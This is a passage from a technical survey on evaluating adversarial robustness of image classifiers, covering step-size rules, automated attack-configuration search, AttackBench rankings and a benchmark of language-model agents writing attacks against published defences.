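They choose α by bisection. The search starts with a range such as 0 to 255, runs the attack for a set number of steps with α at the midpoint, and checks whether the attack broke the internal limit. If it did, the midpoint becomes the upper end of the range; otherwise, it becomes the lower end. If the largest safe step were 1.6, the first seven trials, from 127.5 down to 2.0, would break the limit, and the eighth, at 1.0, would stay within it.

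This search finds the longest step that respects the limit, which may not be the step that raises the loss most. The test would not help with BIM, because clipping keeps every pixel within ε at any step size. Xu and colleagues say that the right step depends on the network and the chosen layers, so one search might serve many images, or the tester could repeat it for each. They don't compare the result with a fixed step.

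They do use a loss-driven rule as a backup. If the penalty becomes so large that it causes a numerical error, the program returns to the last image within the limit, reduces the step size and continues.

### Changing the direction as well

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept Auto-PGD's rule for the step size and replaced its direction. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), borrows from a classical method for problems with narrow ridges, where the plain gradient zigzags. If gₜ is the current gradient, the new direction is

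sₜ = gₜ + βₜsₜ₋₁, where βₜ = −(gₜ · d) / (sₜ₋₁ · d) and d = gₜ₋₁ − gₜ

The attack then takes a step of α · sign(sₜ) and projects it. There is no separate momentum term.

The two-variable loss, which has its maximum at (1, 1), illustrates the correction in the classical method. From (0, 0.5), a gradient step of the best possible length leads to (0.35, 0.31). The gradient there is (1.87, 3.48), which points well to one side of the maximum. With β = 0.072, the corrected direction is (2.80, 2.98), which points straight at the maximum, so the second step can reach it exactly.

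This result doesn't apply to ACG, which doesn't search for the best step length and uses only the signs of the direction's entries. Both directions in the example have two positive entries, so ACG would take the same step with or without the correction. The correction changes the step only when it changes the sign of some pixel's entry.

Yamamura and colleagues nevertheless found that ACG had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on all but one of 64 robust models, with the logit difference as the loss, 100 iterations and five starts. On about three-quarters of the models, a single ACG run did at least as well as five Auto-PGD runs, in less than a third of the time.

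The differences are small in absolute terms. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models, the median gain was 0.4 points and the largest was 1.0. The model with the largest gain had 30.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 29.5% under ACG. AutoAttack, which uses more computation, had already reduced that model's accuracy to 28.4% in Croce and Hein's tests.

Yamamura and colleagues attribute the gain to a more varied search. ACG's points moved farther between iterations, and the wrong class it targeted changed more often. Auto-PGD's success rate had almost levelled off early in the run, while ACG's was still rising at the end. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, changed both the direction and the step-size rule to alter the distance between successive points. The resulting attack, ReACG, beat ACG, especially on ImageNet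 models.

### Where adaptive rules fail

Adapting the step size doesn't help when the gradient is zero, because the attack has no direction to step in. The overconfident CIFAR-10 model from the first section has a cross-entropy gradient of zero almost everywhere, and its accuracy was 78.94% under Auto-PGD and under all six fixed-step versions. With the logit difference as the loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to about 40%.

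The network with k-winners-take-all layers is harder to attack, because its output jumps as the image changes, and no choice of loss removes the jumps. Auto-PGD left about 32% accuracy with either cross-entropy or the logit difference. Square Attack, which ignores gradients, left 20.4% with 5,000 queries. It left 8.0% with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, measured on a sample of 500 images.

Gradient-free search can also beat gradient-based attacks on more typical models. Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four components on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied for first on the other. On the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the nine, it reduced accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for Auto-PGD.

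The halving rule works poorly on models that randomise their input or layers, because their loss changes from one evaluation to the next even if the image stays the same. If this noise is larger than the real improvement per step, only about half of the steps will appear to raise the loss. That is below the 75% threshold, so Auto-PGD will halve α at nearly every checkpoint and act like a schedule fixed in advance. The "best" point may also be one whose measured loss was high by chance. For such models, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step to get a steadier direction. With this change, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the developers had reported in all nine tests on randomised defences, including one where it found 26.3% instead of the reported 52.8%.

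A fixed step can be good enough. In AttackBench's L∞ test on ImageNet, which allowed every attack the same number of model evaluations, Foolbox's BIM scored 98.0, one point more than the best version of untargeted Auto-PGD. Targeted Auto-PGD came first with 99.2.

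## Automated search over whole attack configurations

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, but the tester still has to choose the loss, the iteration count and the number of restarts. These choices interact, so tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives an example from an attack that changes only a few pixels but can change them completely. The attack repeatedly swaps some of its pixels for new ones and keeps each swap that improves the loss. On the two models used for tuning, using the gradient to help pick new pixels was 1.2 and 1.0 points worse than picking them at random. Using the gradient became 1.4 and 0.2 points better once the attack stopped proposing the same pixel twice between accepted swaps, so a tester who had tried it without that rule would have rejected it.

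Searching all the attack settings together can require many runs because the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, three losses, three step schedules, five step sizes and four iteration counts make 180 attack runs. Automated methods try only some of the combinations and use the results to decide which to try next.

### Evolving a sequence of attacks

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) searches for a sequence of attacks, each starting from the image the previous one produced. Between attacks, the program projects the image back into the overall budget.

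For L∞, the search can choose from six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and a seventh option that does nothing. Each attack also gets one of eight values of ε and one of eight iteration counts. There are therefore (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, possible sequences of three attacks. The search doesn't include the step size, which adapts during the run as in Auto-PGD.

The score rewards success and penalises computation:

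(number of images fooled) − c · (T₁ + T₂ + T₃)

where T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the iteration counts and c sets the price of an iteration. A genetic algorithm then looks for the sequence with the best score:

1. Generate a population of random sequences.
2. Score each one on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
3. Create new sequences by combining parts of existing ones and changing some settings at random.
4. Keep the best and repeat.

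The search took three GPU-days. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it settled on two rounds of an attack that targets several wrong classes, followed by 125 steps with a margin loss. Mao and colleagues then tested this sequence on all 10,000 test images:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 51.95% |
| Best single attack from the search | 900 | 50.12% |
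| Best set of attacks run separately | 800 | 49.58% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% |
| Best sequence | 800 | 49.18% |

The sequence does about as well as AutoAttack with a sixth of the gradient evaluations, not counting the three GPU-days spent on the search. It beat AutoAttack by 0.07 to 0.68 points across seven CIFAR-10 models and by about 2 points on two ImageNet models.

The search algorithm made a bigger difference. The best of 100 random sequences left the model with 52.09% accuracy, making it a slightly weaker attack than ordinary PGD, although that search took only eight hours.

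Mao and colleagues also repeated the search separately for each defence, which lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 points on average. A sequence found on one adversarially trained network therefore worked nearly as well on the others they tested. They warn that this may not hold for other kinds of defence. The best sequence also depends on how sequences are scored. When the score was success on a second model, the search selected FGSM and momentum attacks over some of the strongest white-box attacks, which fits the earlier results on transfer.

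### Assembling an attack for an unfamiliar defence

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, searched a wider space because standard attacks often fail on unusual defences in ways that changing the step size can't fix. Their tool chooses among eight attacks, including FGSM and the gradient-free Square Attack, and also selects their parameters and loss functions. It can change the copy of the network it uses to compute gradients, by removing a layer or replacing a derivative that doesn't work with an approximate one, but it always tests the resulting images on the original defence.

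The search goes as follows:

1. Try each possible change to the network with Auto-PGD and the cross-entropy loss, and keep the most helpful one.
2. Draw 100 images that the attacks chosen so far have not fooled.
3. Try 64 attack configurations on them. A statistical model learns from each result which settings tend to work and proposes the next configuration.
4. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 images. Keep the best four of those, test them on 400 images, and keep the winner.
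5. Add the winner to the list and return to line 2, until the list has three attacks.

The score is the share of images fooled, with the loss as a tie-breaker. Line 4 is a form of successive halving, which saves computation by dropping weak candidates early. Each round attacks 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 images, whereas testing all 64 configurations on 400 images would take 25,600. Each attack on the list starts from the original image, unlike the attacks in Mao and colleagues' sequences, and the tool returns the first success.

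Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences. These are some of the results, with times in minutes:

| Defence | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, searched attack | Time, AutoAttack | Time, searched attack | Time, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 226 | 761 |
| Adversarial training with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 462 | 900 |
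| k-winners-take-all layers | 19.82% | 11.11% | 49 | 22 | 189 |
| Rejection of suspicious inputs | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |

On the five leading adversarially trained models, the search changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and on one of them it did slightly worse than AutoAttack. The final attacks ran faster than AutoAttack, but the search and the attack together took longer on all five models.

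The large gains were on defences that reject inputs, add randomness or have misleading gradients. The two largest gains also needed more computation than the standard search. On the input-rejecting defence, using eight attacks instead of three reduced accuracy to 26.87%. On an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all layers, the search with the usual time limit reduced accuracy to 63.56%, close to AutoAttack's estimate of 64.91%. With a limit of 30 seconds per image, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%.

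Some of the attacks the tool found are hard to predict. On one defence with a detector, it chose PGD with a relatively weak loss, because stronger attacks produced overconfident predictions that the detector caught. The chosen attack reduced accuracy to 3.07%, although an attack designed by hand had already reduced it to 0%. The tool can only combine the parts it has, and Yao and colleagues still expect experts to supply new ones.

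They also measured how much each part of the search contributed. On one group of models, tuned versions of four common attacks were 5.5% stronger on average than the best of the four at its library defaults. Removing the choice of loss function from the search lowered its score by 3%. Halving the search time lost at most 0.4 points, so a shorter search keeps most of the benefit.

### Tuning a minimum-norm attack

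*HO-FMN* tunes the fast minimum-norm attack from the previous section. It replaces the attack's fixed loss and update rule with a choice of three losses and three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into steps. One of the optimisers, plain gradient descent, can use either of two step schedules, which makes 12 configurations in total. Each has its own numerical settings, such as the initial step size and momentum.

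For each configuration, the program runs 32 trials on batches of 128 images, with 200 steps per run, and scores each trial by the median size of the perturbations. The first eight trials use settings spread across the range. The program then chooses settings for the other 24 using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It balances settings predicted to score well against settings whose scores are uncertain.

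Tuning one configuration took about 4.4 minutes on a single GPU, so all 12 would take about 53 minutes. Tuning all 12 would require 384 attack runs and nearly 10 million single-image gradients, about ten times as many gradients as AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks need for 1,000 images.

On each of nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the top-ranked configuration lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than the default attack at ε = 8/255. The final test used 1,000 separate images. The gains on three ImageNet models were similar. Six of the nine CIFAR-10 models had the same top configuration, which is close to the original attack but uses the DLR loss instead of the logit difference. Changing only the loss might therefore give much of the improvement without any search, though *HO-FMN* doesn't test this separately.

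*HO-FMN* also reports beating Auto-PGD on seven of the nine models. That count compares whichever of three tuned configurations did best on the test images with the better of two Auto-PGD runs. The top-ranked configuration alone wins on four models, ties on one and loses on four. Most of these differences are under a percentage point, or fewer than ten images. The top-ranked configuration wins on all three ImageNet models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

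The best settings found were sometimes at the edge of the search range. In five of the 27 configurations listed for CIFAR-10, the chosen step size was 8/255, the smallest value allowed, and for one ImageNet model it was 10, the largest. When this happens, better values may lie outside the range, so the tester should widen it and search again.

### Ranking attacks under the same limit

AttackBench compares existing attacks instead of searching for new ones. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes per image. When an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress.

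The score, called optimality, uses the curve of robust accuracy against ε. For every image, the benchmark records the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. Together these form an ideal attack, whose accuracy curve reaches zero at some budget ε₀. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, A is the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀ and A* is the area under the ideal curve, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

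The result ranges from 0, for an attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀, to 1. The AttackBench scores in the earlier sections are this result averaged over the models and multiplied by 100.

The five images from the earlier example have smallest perturbations of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255. Suppose the model classifies all five correctly, and an attack finds perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for the first four but fails on the last. Here ε₀ is 12 and the ideal area is 4.8, as before. The attack's area is 5.4, with the failure counted as 12, so the score is 6.6/7.2, or 92 out of 100.

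One very robust image can inflate the score. If the fifth image needed a perturbation of 60 instead of 12, the same attack would score 99, although it did no better on any image. Attacks whose high scores differ by only a point or two can therefore produce noticeably different perturbations. Scores also depend on which attacks are in the pool, because a new attack that finds smaller perturbations lowers the other attacks' scores.

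No attack performed best under every norm. Targeted Auto-PGD performed best under L∞ on both data sets. DDN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately, performed best on both under L2. Under L1, Auto-PGD and PDPGD each performed best on one data set, with the other close behind.

The average score can also hide a near-total failure on one model. The AdvLib library's version of FAB, one of AutoAttack's four components, scored between 96 and 99 under L∞ on four of the CIFAR-10 models but 0.6 on the fifth, which has k-winners-take-all layers.

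Foolbox's BIM and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's still score very differently when the norm is the same. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's version averaged about 88 and the Toolbox's averaged 22.6. By contrast, the five libraries' versions of L∞ FGSM had identical scores on every CIFAR-10 model, probably because a single sign step leaves little room for different implementation choices.

Some of the detailed scores look wrong. Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD stopped after one forward pass and fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on almost no images. By the formula, its L∞ score should be close to zero, but it is 66, higher than FGSM's 56. The same code ranked first with one image per batch, so the attack's failure seems to come from how the code handles batches.

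### What counts as equal computation

Not all attacks use the full number of passes that AttackBench allows. FGSM takes about 60 passes per image, even with the search over ε, while BIM takes nearly 2,000. The ranking shows what each attack achieves within the limit, which is useful to someone choosing an attack, but it doesn't show which attack achieves the most per gradient. Attacks that use the same number of passes can also differ in running time. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Foolbox's BIM took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 261.

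*Adversarial Frontiers* divides a total number of queries among several attacks instead of setting a separate limit for each. Some of the attacks it selects get only 100 to 200 queries instead of 1,000, because further steps rarely find a smaller perturbation. The saved computation can go to an attack that succeeds on other images.

Tuned and untuned attacks are harder to compare fairly because tuning uses computation that the published figures usually leave out. If a tester will use the tuned attack on many similar models, the search adds little computation per model. For a single model, the fair baseline is a default attack that gets as much computation as the whole search used, for extra restarts, losses and iterations. The main results for all three search systems omit this comparison.

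*HO-FMN*, Mao and colleagues, and the 2026 few-pixel attack paper all use separate images for searching and testing, as a fair ranking of attacks requires. The few-pixel attack's rule against proposing a pixel twice still improved the attack by 1.1 to 2.0 points on new images against robust convolutional ImageNet networks.

Settings tuned for one model may not transfer to another. In *HO-FMN*, the tuned step size for the most common winning configuration ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the nine CIFAR-10 models. The models may need different step sizes, or the step size may matter so little that the search picked values almost arbitrarily. Running each model's tuned settings on the other eight would be a simple way to test this. *HO-FMN* instead recommends a new search for every model.

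### When a default is enough

A fixed default such as AutoAttack is a reasonable choice for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. Search lowered the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 models by less than 0.1 points, which is too little to change any conclusion about them. A fixed attack also makes results comparable between papers. When each model has its own search, a difference between two models may partly reflect how well the searches went.

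A default can also be good because someone once tuned it carefully. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares its single attack, which uses the same rules for every model, with the standard set of three few-pixel attacks. The single attack was stronger than the set or within one point of it on 17 of 18 tests, and used less than half of the set's maximum computation.

Search is most useful for unfamiliar defences, where defaults can be wrong by tens of points. The tester can decide whether to search by running the default first and checking for warning signs of a failed attack, such as zero gradients or large differences between losses. This takes little computation. A search is worthwhile if any of these signs appear, or if the defence has a detector, randomness or an unusual layer. It should include losses and changes to the network as well as step sizes.

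### Language models that write the attack

A search tool needs someone to define its options, whereas a language-model agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such agents do this on 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. The agent had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed budget, and it succeeded if accuracy fell below half of its original value.

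The best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded on 11 of the 51. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the teaching versions, with 18 of 24. Research code was harder mainly because it was messy or old, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. These models are old as of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to current agents. The benchmark may also run some defences with poor settings, and Carlini and colleagues caution that a success isn't conclusive evidence against the original method.

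The agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, then extend it to an iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31 of the 51 defences passed the first stage, 22 the second, 13 the third and 11 the last. The agent therefore failed on 29 defences before it had a usable gradient, and on only two when moving from FGSM to an iterative attack.
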